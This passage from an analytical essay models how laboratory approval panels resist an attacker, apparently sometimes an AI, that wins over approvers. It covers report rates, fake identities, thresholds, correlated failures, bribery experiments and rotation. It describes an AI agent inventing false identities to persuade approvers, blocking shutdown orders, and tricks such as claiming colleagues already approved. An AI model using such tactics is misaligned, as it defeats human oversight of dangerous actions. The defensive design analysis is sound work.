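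If the laboratory ignores half of all reports at random, the effective report probability falls from 0.1 to 0.05. The attacker's chance of capturing six people before the laboratory heeds a report rises from 18% to 40%, and its chance of capturing twelve rises from 3.2% to 16%.

It is worse to wait for a pattern before acting. For the campaign to end only at the $r$-th report, the chance of $c$ captures first is

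$$\left(\frac{p}{p+d}\right)^c \sum_{j=0}^{r-1} \binom{c+j-1}{j}\left(\frac{d}{p+d}\right)^j.$$

The sum adds the cases in which the attacker succeeds after no reports, one report, and so on up to $r-1$. If the laboratory acts on the second report, the attacker has a 44% chance of capturing six people. If it acts on the third, the chance is 68%. A laboratory that waits for three complaints will therefore probably act too late, although one odd message from a stranger may seem too little to justify an investigation.

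The same formula describes an attacker with several false identities. If the attacker loses only the identity that the target was talking to when it is reported, an attacker with three identities survives two reports and also has a 68% chance of six captures. The agent in AISI's test invented its identities, and an AI system can easily produce new ones. If it never runs out of identities, it loses only individual targets to reports, and a larger pool no longer gives protection.

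The ceiling that Mariani and colleagues assume holds only while false identities are hard to obtain. A laboratory can keep them hard to obtain by letting approvers discuss requests only through staff accounts, which it issues after meeting each person. It can also warn the whole pool after the first report and ask who else has had a similar conversation. If that exposes the other two identities, the attacker's chance of six captures returns to 18%.

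## At what point does adding approvers stop helping?

A laboratory that distrusts a panel of five could appoint two more people, but whether that helps depends on the approval threshold. If a majority must still approve, the threshold rises from three to four, and the attacker has to get another of its people onto the panel. If three approvals are still enough, the attacker can get them from seven people instead of five.

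The table shows the attacker's chance when it has captured six people in a pool of 60:

| Approvers | Majority must approve | Three approvals are enough | Two approvals are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | – | – |
| 3 | 2.4% | 0.06% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 0.54% | 0.54% | 7.4% |
| 7 | 0.10% | 1.7% | 14% |
| 9 | 0.013% | 3.8% | 22% |

Under majority rule, each extra pair of approvers divides the risk by at least four. With 13 approvers, a majority is seven, so the risk is zero until the attacker wins over a seventh person.

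A laboratory can easily end up in the last column by accident. Suppose it requires two signatures and only two people can sign, which gives a risk of 0.85%. It then authorises three more people so that somebody is always available. It still requires two signatures, but the risk has risen to 7.4%, almost nine times as high.

### When a majority gets worse as it grows

Majority panels usually improve with size. To see why, suppose each approver has a 10% chance of being captured, independently of the others, and two people join a 3-of-5 panel to make it 4-of-7. The newcomers change the result in only two situations. They prevent the attacker from controlling the panel if exactly three of the original five are captured and both newcomers are honest, which happens 0.66% of the time. They give the attacker control if exactly two of the original five and both newcomers are captured, which happens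 0.07% of the time. The attacker's chance of controlling the panel therefore falls by 0.58 percentage points, from 0.86% to 0.27%.

If each approver has a 60% chance of being captured, adding the newcomers helps the attacker, because they turn a captured panel into a safe one 5.5% of the time and a safe panel into a captured one 8.3% of the time. The attacker's chance of winning is 60% with one approver, 64.8% with three and 68.3% with five.

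Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, prove that each pair of members added to a majority vote lowers the majority's chance of error if each member errs less than half the time, and raises it if each member errs more than half the time. They were studying aircraft software for NASA, where several teams write the same program and the computer uses the majority answer.

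For other rules, the turning point on large panels is the share of members who must approve, $k/n$. If four fifths must approve and the attacker has captured 60% of the pool, larger panels help again, and the risk falls from 34% with five approvers to 17% with ten and 9% with fifteen.

Extra approvers help very little close to the turning point. *How to generate a fault-resilient network at a lower cost* gives an upper bound on the risk. On a large majority panel, each extra approver multiplies that bound by about 0.6 if 10% of people are captured and by 0.98 if 40% are.

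A laboratory also has to consider who the extra approvers would be, since it has probably appointed its best people already. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls whether to add less competent members a notorious question in committee design. The same two situations determine the answer here. Adding two newcomers to the 3-of-5 panel reduces the risk as long as each has less than a 25% chance of being captured, even though the original members have only a 10% chance. At 20% the risk falls from 0.86% to 0.63%, and at 30% it rises to 1.1%. The newcomers can be much weaker than the original members because only one newcomer has to resist capture to prevent a loss.

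### One argument that sways everybody

An attacker seems unlikely to win over 60% of a pool one person at a time, but a shared cause, such as a forged emergency, could sway that many at once.

Take the extreme version first. With probability $q$, one shared cause sways the whole panel, and otherwise the approvers behave as in the table above. If $r$ is the risk from the table, the total risk is

$$P = q + (1-q)\,r.$$

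With $q = 1\%$ and majority rule, the risk is 3.4% with three approvers, 1.5% with five, 1.1% with seven and 1.0% with nine. Adding any number of approvers beyond seven lowers the risk by at most another tenth of a percentage point. Raising the threshold doesn't get the risk below 1% either. It is still 1% when all five members of a panel must agree.

Approvers who vote alone can still be wrong for a shared reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who never influence one another can make the same mistake because they saw the same evidence, learned the same way of thinking or worked in the same conditions. Five approvers in separate rooms will probably all be wrong if they have read the same forged incident report.

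Engineers have the same problem with backup equipment. A power station may have three pumps when it needs only one, but a flood can stop all three. The NRC, which regulates US nuclear plants, concludes from operating experience that such common-cause failures contribute significantly to safety systems being unavailable.

The simplest engineering model uses a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting the whole group. Here, $q$ is the beta factor times the chance that any one approver gives in. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures*, a 2022 report on digital control systems in nuclear plants, includes a scoring method by Humphreys that rates a system on eight features. The beta factor ranges from 0.001 for the best possible scores to 0.3 for the worst. If each approver has a 10% chance of giving in, $q$ ranges from 0.01% to 3%.

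The useful size of a panel depends heavily on where $q$ falls in that range. At 3%, a panel of five has a risk of 3.5% and no larger panel gets below 3%, so there is little reason to add more approvers. At 0.01%, going from nine approvers to eleven still halves the risk. Humphreys designed the scale for equipment, so it gives only a rough idea of what $q$ might be for people, and a determined attacker's persuasion could easily push $q$ above the top of the scale.

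Engineers reduce shared failures by making components less alike. The NRC treats components as likely to fail together if they have a similar mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Similarly, approvers might be likely to fail together if they have the same job, training, manager or sources of information. A laboratory could require one approver to check the access logs, another to phone the requester and a third to ask the requester's manager. *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014), another nuclear study, warns that diversity reduces common-cause failures but never eliminates them.

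### Causes that sway only some of the panel

A shared cause may sway only some of the approvers. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 405 common-cause failures at US nuclear plants between 1997 and 2020. Only 69 of them, about one in six, were complete failures of the group. Engineers therefore often use an alpha-factor model, which estimates separately how often a failure affects exactly one component, exactly two, and so on.

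The chance of joint failure also depends on the cause. Ma and colleagues describe starting estimates that are two to three times the all-cause average for environmental causes, such as heat or fire, and about half the average for faults inside a component, such as wear. By analogy, false news about the whole company is probably more likely to sway several approvers together than one person's debts or grievances are. But a laboratory has no record of past attacks to use for such estimates. Even the nuclear industry is running short of data, since its common-cause failures fell from about 33 a year at the start of the period to about three a year at the end.

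Other models describe the events as shocks. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) covers two standard kinds. A lethal shock disables every component, like the all-or-nothing cause above. In the binomial failure rate model, each shock gives every component an independent chance of failing.

The second kind can make a panel worse as it grows. Suppose that in 99% of attacks each approver has a 10% chance of giving in, and in the other 1% the attacker has an argument that works on 60% of people. Under majority rule the risk is 10.5% with one approver, 1.5% with five and 0.78% with thirteen. After that it rises slowly towards 1%, because the extra approvers have already almost removed the risk from ordinary attacks but keep making it more likely that the strong argument persuades a majority.

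Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in one of their software examples, where seven versions of a program were best and further versions made the system less reliable, though still more reliable than a single version. In another example, adding versions helped at first but eventually made the system less reliable than a single version. They chose the numbers in these examples themselves, because nobody had yet measured how often independently written programs fail on the same input.

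### Graded correlation

A model is more realistic if susceptibility, the share of people who would give in to a given attack, varies continuously from one attack to the next instead of taking only two values.

This variation makes the approvers' votes correlated, even if they never speak to each other. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. Independent coins would both land tails 25% of the time, but these do so 26% of the time because they share the same condition. Votes are independent only if susceptibility never changes, so even approvers who rarely give in can tend to give in together.

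A common choice for susceptibility is a beta distribution. Beta(1,9) has an average of 10%. Most attacks under it are weak, but susceptibility exceeds 20% in about one attack in seven and exceeds 50% in one attack in 512. Given the susceptibility, the number of approvers who give in is binomial. Averaging over all the possible susceptibilities gives a beta-binomial distribution, and for Beta(1,9) the risk has a simple form:

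$$P(X \ge k) = \frac{n}{n+9} \times \frac{n-1}{n+8} \times \cdots \times \frac{n-k+1}{n-k+10}.$$

For a 3-of-5 panel this is $\frac{5}{14} \times \frac{4}{13} \times \frac{3}{12}$, or 2.7%. If every approver instead had a constant 10% chance of giving in, the risk would be 0.86%. The average approver is equally reliable in both cases, but correlation more than triples the risk.

*Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2025) shows how people could come to vote this way. In its model, some people never change their minds, and everyone else repeatedly copies the opinion of a randomly chosen person. If one person always argues for the attacker and nine always argue against, the number of the others who support the attacker at any moment has exactly this beta-binomial distribution. With ten firm supporters and 90 firm opponents, the share of the others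 who support the attacker still averages 10% but varies much less. The risk for a 3-of-5 panel drops to 1.05%, close to what it would be if approvers voted independently. So one way to weaken the correlation is to have more people in the building whose opinions don't depend on their colleagues'.

Under majority rule, no panel size brings the Beta(1,9) risk below about 0.2%. Imagine an attack with a susceptibility of 30%. On a panel of five, three people might give in by bad luck. On a panel of 1,000, the number who give in will be close to 300, and the attacker will almost certainly fail. If the susceptibility is 55%, about 550 will give in, and it will almost certainly succeed. A very large panel removes the luck of who happens to be on it, and the result depends only on whether susceptibility exceeds the threshold share:

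$$\lim_{n\to\infty} P(\text{capture}) = P\left(\text{susceptibility} > \frac{k}{n}\right).$$

For Beta(1,9) and a majority, this limit is $(1/2)^9$, or 1 in 512. Eckhardt and Lee derive the same limit for programs, and Braha and de Aguiar derive it for voters. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a huge group's performance is only "as good as the facts" it has been given, so enlarging the group doesn't help if the evidence would mislead most people.

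A laboratory cannot work out how low this limit is from the correlation between pairs of approvers. The next table compares three models in which every approver has an overall 10% chance of giving in. In the all-or-nothing model, there is a 1% chance that everyone gives in together, and otherwise each approver independently has a 9.1% chance of giving in. The correlation between two approvers is 0.09, exactly the same as in the graded Beta(1,9) model.

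| Panel | Independent | All or nothing | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 3.3% | 4.5% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| 11 of 21 | 0.0001% | 1.0% | 0.65% |
| 51 of 101 | almost 0 | 1.0% | 0.27% |
| Limit | 0 | 1.0% | 0.20% |

Graded correlation is worse for a small panel, because moderately strong attacks are common and often win over three people out of five, but the all-or-nothing cause is worse for a very large panel. A laboratory could not tell which of the two it faced by surveying its staff and measuring how often pairs of people fell for the same trick, because many different models can produce the same pairwise figure. Lagos and Ávila set 31 failure models to the same pairwise figure for their tests.

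Anyone who assumes that approvers fail independently will also appoint too few of them. In the software example that Eckhardt and Lee consider most realistic, getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take five programs if they failed independently, but it takes seventeen because their failures are correlated.

Stronger correlation makes extra members almost useless. Lago and colleagues reported that nine AI judges gave about as much information as two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44 under the usual formula for averaging correlated votes. If members' susceptibility followed a beta distribution with that correlation and an average of 10%, an attacker would have at least about a 7% chance of winning over a majority, however large the panel. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) makes the general point that there is little reason to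 add voters who will all vote the same way.

Correlation can also come from one influential colleague. Suppose a panel has a lead reviewer, everyone has a 10% chance of being captured, and each of the others copies the lead's vote 30% of the time. The risk is then 4.8% with five approvers and 3.4% with nine. It keeps falling as the panel grows because, even when the lead is captured, only 37% of the others are expected to approve, which is less than a majority. If they copy the lead half the time, that share rises to 55%. Adding approvers then increases the risk, from 7.6% with five towards 10%, the chance of capturing the lead alone.

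*Bridging Dependence* (2026), which studies such opinion leaders, gives a condition for large groups to get the right answer whatever the leader does. Voters must copy the leader less often than $\Delta p/(\Delta p + 1)$, where $\Delta p$ is their chance of backing the right option when they decide for themselves, minus their chance of backing the wrong one. If those chances are 90% and 10%, the limit is about 44%.

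### An attacker who wants a refusal

With graded correlation, raising the threshold helps much more than enlarging the panel. Under Beta(1,9), requiring four approvals out of five instead of three cuts the risk from 2.7% to 0.5%. Enlarging the panel from five to 21 while still requiring a majority cuts it only to 0.65%.

The drawback is that a high threshold makes the panel easier to block. To stop a request, an attacker needs only $n-k+1$ captured approvers to refuse. The two risks move in opposite directions, as the next table shows for a panel of five with six captured people in the pool of 60:

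| Approvals needed | Captured approvers needed to pass a request | Risk | Captured approvers needed to block one | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 42% | 5 | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 2 | 7.4% | 4 | 0.015% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.54% | 3 | 0.54% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.015% | 2 | 7.4% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.0001% | 1 | 42% |

Blocking also explains why a laboratory might prefer a 3-of-5 panel to a 3-of-3 panel. One captured member can block a 3-of-3 panel, which gives the attacker a 27.5% chance of blocking a request. Adding a fourth and fifth approver reduces that chance to 0.54%, though it also raises the risk of wrongly passing a request from 0.06% to 0.54%.

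Blocking some requests does little harm. A laboratory that can't release its model weights this week can usually release them next week. But blocking a security patch leaves the hole open, and blocking an order to shut down a misbehaving AI system leaves it running, and an attacker might want either outcome. Blocking is also safer for a captured approver than approving a bad request, because refusing an unusual request looks careful, while an approver who lets a bad one through may have to explain it afterwards.

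Honest approvers can also block sound requests because they are ill, on holiday or mistaken. If each independently has a 10% chance of failing to approve a sound request, the request passes 99.1% of the time when three approvals out of five are enough. That falls to 92% when four are required and 59% when all five are. The laboratory could send a blocked request to a new panel, but an attacker could use the same right to resubmit a malicious request.

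Blockchain designers call the two goals safety and liveness. Safety means that honest computers never accept conflicting results, and liveness means that they eventually reach a result. *Towards Scaling Blockchain Systems via Sharding* describes the standard method, which uses $3f+1$ computers and requires $2f+1$ of them to agree, so $f$ hostile or broken computers can't block a decision by staying silent. With $f = 2$, that is a 5-of-7 rule. A human panel can do the equivalent by keeping its threshold low enough for a sound request to pass even when the expected number of people are absent or captured.

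A shared cause can also block approval. For example, a forged warning that someone has tampered with all of this week's requests might persuade every approver to refuse, whatever the panel's size or threshold.

### Choosing the size and the threshold

Raising the threshold to prevent wrong approvals makes blocking easier, but a laboratory can offset this by adding approvers. In the next table, every panel after the first has roughly the same risk of wrongly passing a request. The figures use the graded Beta(1,9) model for both kinds of attack.

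| Panel | Attacker passes a request | Attacker blocks a request |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.50% | 11% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.48% | 6.3% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.45% | 4.1% |
| 7 of 11 | 0.43% | 3.0% |

The first decision is therefore what share of the panel must approve, which should depend on whether wrongly approving an action is worse than wrongly blocking it. One panel can use different thresholds for different actions. With six captured people in the pool of 60, a panel of seven could require five approvals to release model weights, which gives the attacker a 0.002% chance of forcing a release. The same panel could require only two approvals to pause an AI system. To prevent the pause, an attacker would need six captured people among the seven, which has a chance of about 1 in 7 million. But the attacker could force an unnecessary pause 14% of the time, so the lower threshold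 makes sense only if a pause does little harm.

The second decision is how many approvers to have. *More, better or different?* (2024), a study of jury size and competence, reviews earlier work that weighs members' salaries against the cost of wrong decisions. The laboratory can use the same method for an approval panel, with delay and blocking included in the cost. It should stop adding approvers when the next ones would reduce the expected loss by less than they cost.

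Suppose a leak would cost a laboratory $100 million, the panel decides by majority, six people in the pool are captured, and $q$ is 1%. Going from five approvers to seven reduces the risk by 0.44 percentage points, which is worth about $440,000 per panel. Going from seven to nine is worth $85,000, and going from nine to eleven is worth $12,000. The laboratory should stop at seven if two more approvers cost $100,000 in time and delay, and at nine if they cost $50,000. This assumes that people check requests as carefully on a panel of nine as on a panel of five.

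The shared cause hardly affects these amounts because it adds the same 1% to the risk of every panel. With $q = 0$, going from five to seven approvers would still be worth about $440,000. But the shared cause does affect what else the laboratory should spend money on, because halving $q$, perhaps by giving approvers separate sources of information, would be worth about $500,000 per panel, more than the sixth and seventh approvers together.

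## Do people approve differently on larger or rotating panels?

The formulas so far use the same persuasion rate, $p$, for an approver regardless of the panel's size or how long they serve on it. But an approver on a large panel may feel that their vote hardly matters, and one who will soon leave the panel has less to gain from doing somebody a favour.

### Votes that decide nothing are cheap

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2000) shows how much an attacker could gain when voters feel that one vote hardly matters. In its example, three neighbours own a green space, and a developer wants to buy it for very little and build houses on it. The sale needs two of the three votes, and each neighbour would lose an amount $\theta$ from it. The developer offers to pay each neighbour slightly more than $\theta$ for a yes vote if it is decisive, meaning that exactly one other neighbour also votes yes, and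 nothing otherwise.

If the other two neighbours vote the same way, a neighbour's own vote doesn't change the outcome. If they split, voting yes costs the neighbour $\theta$ but earns slightly more than that. Voting yes is therefore never worse than voting no and sometimes better, so all three vote yes. No single vote is then decisive, so the developer owes them nothing.

The same trick works on a 3-of-5 panel if the attacker makes the offer to at least four approvers. Promising each other to refuse doesn't protect them, because the attacker can add a tiny payment for yes votes that aren't decisive, and each approver then does better by breaking the promise.

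Threatening to dismiss approvers may not help either. Suppose an employer dismisses the whole panel whenever a bad request gets through. A sole approver would want a bribe worth at least as much as the job. But a panel member who thinks the request will pass regardless expects to lose the job however they vote, so the threat gives them no reason to reject it.

But free capture requires strong conditions. The attacker has to see how everyone voted, or it can't tell which votes were decisive. If votes are secret, it can base payment only on the result, and capturing a 3-of-5 panel costs slightly more than $3\theta$. The rule must also allow approval without a unanimous vote. When all five must agree, every yes vote is decisive and the attacker has to pay for all of them.

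The approvers must also believe that the attacker would pay, so an attacker who looks richer may have to pay less.

Finally, approvers must not mind the act of voting yes. Suppose that an approver who signs a bad request suffers blame or guilt worth $\theta$, on top of the $\theta$ they lose if it passes. By Dal Bó's reasoning, the attacker's cheapest plan for a 3-of-5 panel is then to pay four approvers $\theta$ each to sign, or $4\theta$ in total. The attacker still doesn't have to pay them for the harm the request does, because it would pass even if any one of the four refused.

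Visible votes therefore make approvers accountable, but they also let the attacker see whom to pay. Dal Bó recommends secrecy unless individuals face strong, well-informed pressure to vote well. A laboratory might get the benefits of both visibility and secrecy by showing votes only to an internal auditor, although an approver could still send the attacker a screenshot.

Another of his remedies is to let approvers change the voting rule. If any one of them can secretly demand a unanimous vote after hearing the attacker's offers, the attacker has to compensate all five. But this gives every approver a veto, so one captured member could block a sound request.

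### When buying everyone costs less than buying enough

Dal Bó's attacker can tie each payment to the whole pattern of votes. In *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024), the buyer can pay each member only for that member's own vote. Each member privately knows how much they would lose if the proposal passed, and that loss is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The buyer wants to be certain of winning, even if members settle on the voting pattern that is worst for the buyer.

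Suppose a proposal needs two votes out of three. If the buyer bribes only two members, the third votes no, so the proposal needs both bribed votes. A member who would lose almost 1, and who expects the other to accept, won't take much less than 1. The buyer therefore has to offer each of them 1, for a total of 2.

If the buyer bribes all three, no member can be sure of being decisive. A member with loss $v$ accepts a bribe $b$ if $b > v\pi$, where $\pi$ is the chance that their vote decides the result. Suppose the other two accept whenever their losses are below some cutoff $v$. Each then accepts with probability $v$, and exactly one of them accepts with probability $2v(1-v)$. A member whose own loss is right at the cutoff therefore expects a yes vote to cost

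$$v \times 2v(1-v) = 2v^2(1-v).$$

This is largest at $v = 2/3$, where it equals $8/27$, or about 0.30. If the bribe is slightly higher, no cutoff can hold, because a member at the cutoff would always rather accept. All three members then accept, and the buyer pays just over $8/9$ in total. That is less than half the price of two votes, and less than the bribe of 1 that a sole approver would need.

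For a panel of $n$ with threshold $k$, the buyer's total cost with these evenly spread losses is

$$k\binom{n}{k}\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^k\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)^{n-k}.$$

The next table applies this formula to several panels. The unit is the largest loss that any approver could suffer.

| Panel | Cost of bribing just enough people | Cost of bribing everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
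| 2 of 3 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 1.04 |
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 1.18 |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 1.30 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 1.64 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 5 |

Under majority rule, bribing a panel of nine approvers costs only 30% more than bribing a single approver. On a five-member panel, requiring all five members to agree instead of four triples the cost. The panels in Name-Correa and Yildirim's model are also expensive to bribe because each member holds a veto.

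The discount depends on members being unsure about each other. In another of Louis-Sidois and Musolff's examples, everyone knows that each of the three members would lose ½ if the proposal passed. If the buyer offers each of them ¼, one can accept while the other two refuse. Neither refuser gains by switching to yes, because that would pass the proposal and they would lose ½ to gain ¼. To be certain of winning, the buyer has to pay two members ½ each, so bribing the third saves nothing.

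### Which parts carry over to persuasion?

An approver who thinks their vote won't matter needs less reason to say yes, whether that reason is money, flattery or a wish to avoid an argument. An attacker can encourage this belief simply by separately telling each of the five approvers that three colleagues have already agreed. If the approvers vote one after another and can see the count, the last two may be right that their votes won't matter. A laboratory can prevent this by hiding the count until everyone has voted and warning approvers to ignore claims about their colleagues.

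The belief doesn't affect an approver who is sincerely convinced. Someone who thinks releasing the file is right wants the request to pass, so being decisive is one more reason to vote yes. That approver is as likely to vote yes alone as on a panel of nine.

The table's prices don't apply to persuasion by argument either. The buyer in the table saves money by spreading small bribes over everybody, but an attacker with a good argument doesn't pay per vote. It is limited by how many people it can talk to and by the risk that one of them reports it. A larger panel can therefore raise $p$ for reluctant approvers and leave it unchanged for convinced ones, and an attacker who uses both bribes and arguments will meet both kinds.

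### Two officials and a bribe

Many organisations require two people to sign off on a decision, a rule called the four-eyes principle. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it with 192 participants at the University of Munich. In each of ten rounds, a briber could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. The official could reject the money, keep it and do nothing, or keep it and do the briber a favour. The favour cost the official 4 units and earned the briber 16, but took 24 from other participants or from a donation to a medical charity. The instructions never mentioned bribery.

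Some officials decided alone and others in pairs. If a pair disagreed, they voted again, and if they still disagreed, they chatted online for a minute. If that didn't settle it, the honest choice won, so either official could veto the dishonest one.

Lone officials completed a corrupt deal in 25% of cases. If two such officials decided independently, both would agree to a deal only about 6% of the time. The pairs agreed 47% of the time when each official received the full bribe, and 42% when they split it.

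According to the voting records, the increase came from cases where the two officials disagreed at first. When both received the full bribe, they agreed at first on a corrupt deal in 24% of cases, about the same as the rate for lone officials. They disagreed at first in another 32%, and 73% of those disagreements ended in a corrupt deal, so almost half of the corrupt deals began with one official voting against. When the officials split the bribe, 53% of initial disagreements ended in a corrupt deal.

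The chats help explain why. Of 132 separate statements, 56% were about how to earn more from the briber, and only 12% mentioned the harm to others. When someone mentioned the harm, an argument about money usually followed, and most of those conversations ended in a corrupt deal.

A simple calculation shows what this could mean for a panel. Suppose two approvers must both agree, each starts out in favour of the attacker's request with probability 0.2, and disagreements end in approval with probability $s$. The request passes with probability

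$$0.2^2 + 2(0.2)(0.8)s.$$

If nobody changes their mind, the attacker's chance of approval is 4%. It rises to 27% with $s = 0.73$ and 21% with $s = 0.53$, both higher than the 20% against a single approver. Two approvers are worse than one whenever $s$ exceeds one half, whatever their starting probability of approving. A laboratory could avoid this by making every refusal final, but an approver who refused because of a misunderstanding could then never correct the mistake.

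Real approvers would probably give in less often than these students did. Both officials in the experiment gained from the bribe, so the one arguing for it was offering the other more money. On an approval panel, a captured member's colleagues may gain nothing. The officials also faced the same briber for ten rounds, which gave them time to build a profitable relationship. The exact percentages are uncertain because the experiment had only 16 pairs in which each official received the full bribe and 12 in which they split it.

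Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, also found that groups were more corrupt than individuals, in both China and Germany and among both bribers and officials. The exception was German women, who were less corrupt in groups.

However, groups of bribers don't always behave worse than individuals. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) tested the four-eyes rule on the people offering the bribe. The rule made no difference when the game was played once, but it reduced bribes when the game was repeated. A laboratory could apply the same rule by requiring two people to file each request. This might discourage a dishonest employee who files requests regularly, but the result gives little reason to expect it to stop a single theft.

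### What rotation does to a bribe

Because a bribe is illegal, neither side can go to court if the other breaks the deal, so an official can take the money and do nothing. An official who will meet the briber again has a reason to deliver, because the briber may pay again, but rotation removes that reason.

*Staff Rotation* (Abbink 1999; journal version 2004) tested this at the University of Bonn. A firm could send an official up to 9 talers (the experiment's currency), and the official received three times that amount. The official then chose between an honest decision, which paid each of them 36 talers, and a corrupt one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30 but cost 3 talers to each of the 16 other people in the session. An official who cared only about money and would never meet the firm again would take the bribe and then decide honestly. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% chance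 of discovery, in which case both players lost everything they had earned.

In one version, the same firm and official stayed together for 30 rounds. In the other, with 54 participants, the computer paired them afresh each round. Rotation had a large effect:

| | Fixed pairs | New pairs each round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
| Rounds with a corrupt decision | 43.3% | 14.3% |

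Officials in the rotating version made fewer corrupt decisions, partly because firms offered them less and partly because they were less likely to return the favour when they did receive an offer. In fixed pairs, firms' later bribes averaged 3.4 talers more after a corrupt decision than after an honest one, compared with only 1.2 talers more with rotation. Even with rotation, one decision in seven was corrupt, as some officials returned a favour to a stranger despite having little reason to expect a reward.

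In later experiments, rotation consistently changed how officials behaved, but its effect on bribers varied. In Bühren (2020), *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries were more likely to keep a bribe and do nothing in return when they dealt with strangers. German firms expected this and offered fewer and smaller bribes, but Chinese firms did not cut theirs significantly.

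In *The Effects of Staff-rotation in Public Administration on the Decision to Bribe*, Fišar, Krčál and colleagues (2019) studied officials who had committed to returning any bribe they accepted. Rotation reduced the share of bribes they accepted and the number of harmful decisions, but just as many firms offered bribes. A laboratory that rotates its panels should therefore still expect attackers to try.

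Rotation may also work only if it includes everyone involved. In *Improving Truthful Reporting of Polluting Firms by Rotating Inspectors* (Shen, Betz and colleagues, 2020), a firm reported its emissions, a verifier checked the report, and an official could make a further spot check. Rotating all the participants made firms and verifiers more honest, but rotating only some did not. No form of rotation significantly changed what the officials did. Replacing approvers one at a time may have this drawback, because although the attacker has less time to win over each newcomer, it keeps its relationship with the other four.

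### Why rotation may not stop an honest mistake

These experiments tested whether rotation breaks an exchange of favours. An approver who believes a request is safe isn't returning a favour and doesn't need to meet the attacker again. If an argument convinces 30% of one panel, it will probably convince about 30% of the next.

Suppose an attacker can make its case quickly to every member of a panel. If $p = 0.3$ and the same five people serve all year, its chance of capturing the panel is 16.3%. If the laboratory appoints four panels a year, the attacker can try the argument on each, and its chance of capturing at least one rises to 51%. (This assumes that people who resist the argument once will keep resisting it, and that nobody reports the attacker.)

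Now suppose the attacker relies on bribes, and rotation cuts $p$ from 0.3 to 0.1, roughly the same proportional drop as in corrupt decisions in Abbink's experiment. The chance of capturing at least one of the four panels is then 3.4%. Rotation therefore makes the briber about five times less likely to succeed, but the persuader three times more likely.

An attacker who spends weeks befriending an approver before asking for anything falls in between. The approver may say yes partly out of gratitude, and rotation can end the friendship before the attacker makes the request.

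Some bribes also work when panels rotate. *Bribery: Greed versus Reciprocity* (Gneezy et al., 2016) points out that greed alone can explain why a bribe works if payment credibly depends on the briber's success. An attacker who promises to pay once the file is out doesn't have to trust the approver to return a favour. But the approver has to trust the attacker to pay, which is harder with a stranger.

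### Does anyone still check?

An approver can also let a bad request through without being bribed or persuaded, by assuming that someone else has checked it. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that adding guards to a nuclear site can make it less secure. An extra guard may be the insider who steals the material. Guards may pay less attention because others are on duty, and managers who feel safer may take more risks.

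An extra insider is less dangerous on an approval panel than among armed guards, as long as the threshold rises with the panel's size. An armed guard can do great harm alone, while a captured approver still needs two more votes to pass a request that requires three.

Reduced attention is harder to rule out. Suppose an approver expects each colleague to pass a bad request 10% of the time. On a 3-of-5 panel, the approver's own vote decides the result only if exactly two of the other four approve, and the chance of that is

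$$\binom{4}{2}(0.1)^2(0.9)^2 = 4.9\%.$$

The chance that one approver's vote decides the result is 18% on a 2-of-3 panel, 1.5% on a 4-of-7 panel, and 0.5% on a 5-of-9 panel. An approver who cares only about the result therefore has about a tenth as much reason to check carefully on a panel of nine as on a panel of five.

Carelessness partly corrects itself, because each careful vote is more likely to matter when colleagues are careless. But the correction may not be enough. Suppose approvers think a check is worth the trouble only if their vote has at least a 5% chance of being decisive, and approve on trust whenever they skip it. They will skip more checks until that chance reaches 5%. On a panel of five, each approver then skips 10% of checks, and 0.9% of bad requests pass. On a panel of nine, each skips 21%, and 2.2% of bad requests pass, more than twice as many as on the smaller panel.

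This example assumes that approvers care only about the result. People also want to do their job properly and avoid blame, and these reasons to check don't weaken as the panel grows if the laboratory can see who checked what. Giving each approver a separate task helps to prevent shared mistakes and makes it harder for approvers to assume that someone else has done the checking. Without separate tasks, one member could do the checking while the rest rely on that member, as in Name-Correa and Yildirim's model.

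The bribery experiments give little direct evidence about attention, because the officials in Schikora's and Abbink's studies already knew what each choice would do and had nothing to investigate.

Overconfident managers can undo the benefit of a larger panel even if the approvers stay alert. If each approver has an independent 10% chance of giving in, going from 3-of-5 to 4-of-7 cuts the risk per request from 0.86% to 0.27%. If the laboratory then feels safe enough to consider four times as many dangerous requests, the total risk rises to about 1.1%, which is higher than with the smaller panel.

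### How large should the panel be if $p$ rises with it?

The next table shows the attacker's chance of winning a majority when it can approach everyone on the panel. A sole approver has a 10% chance of giving in. In the second column, each approver's chance stays at 10% at any panel size. In the third, it rises by one percentage point for each added approver, and in the fourth, by two.

| Approvers | $p$ stays at 10% | $p$ rises 1 point per added approver | $p$ rises 2 points per added approver |
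|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 1.5% | 4.6% |
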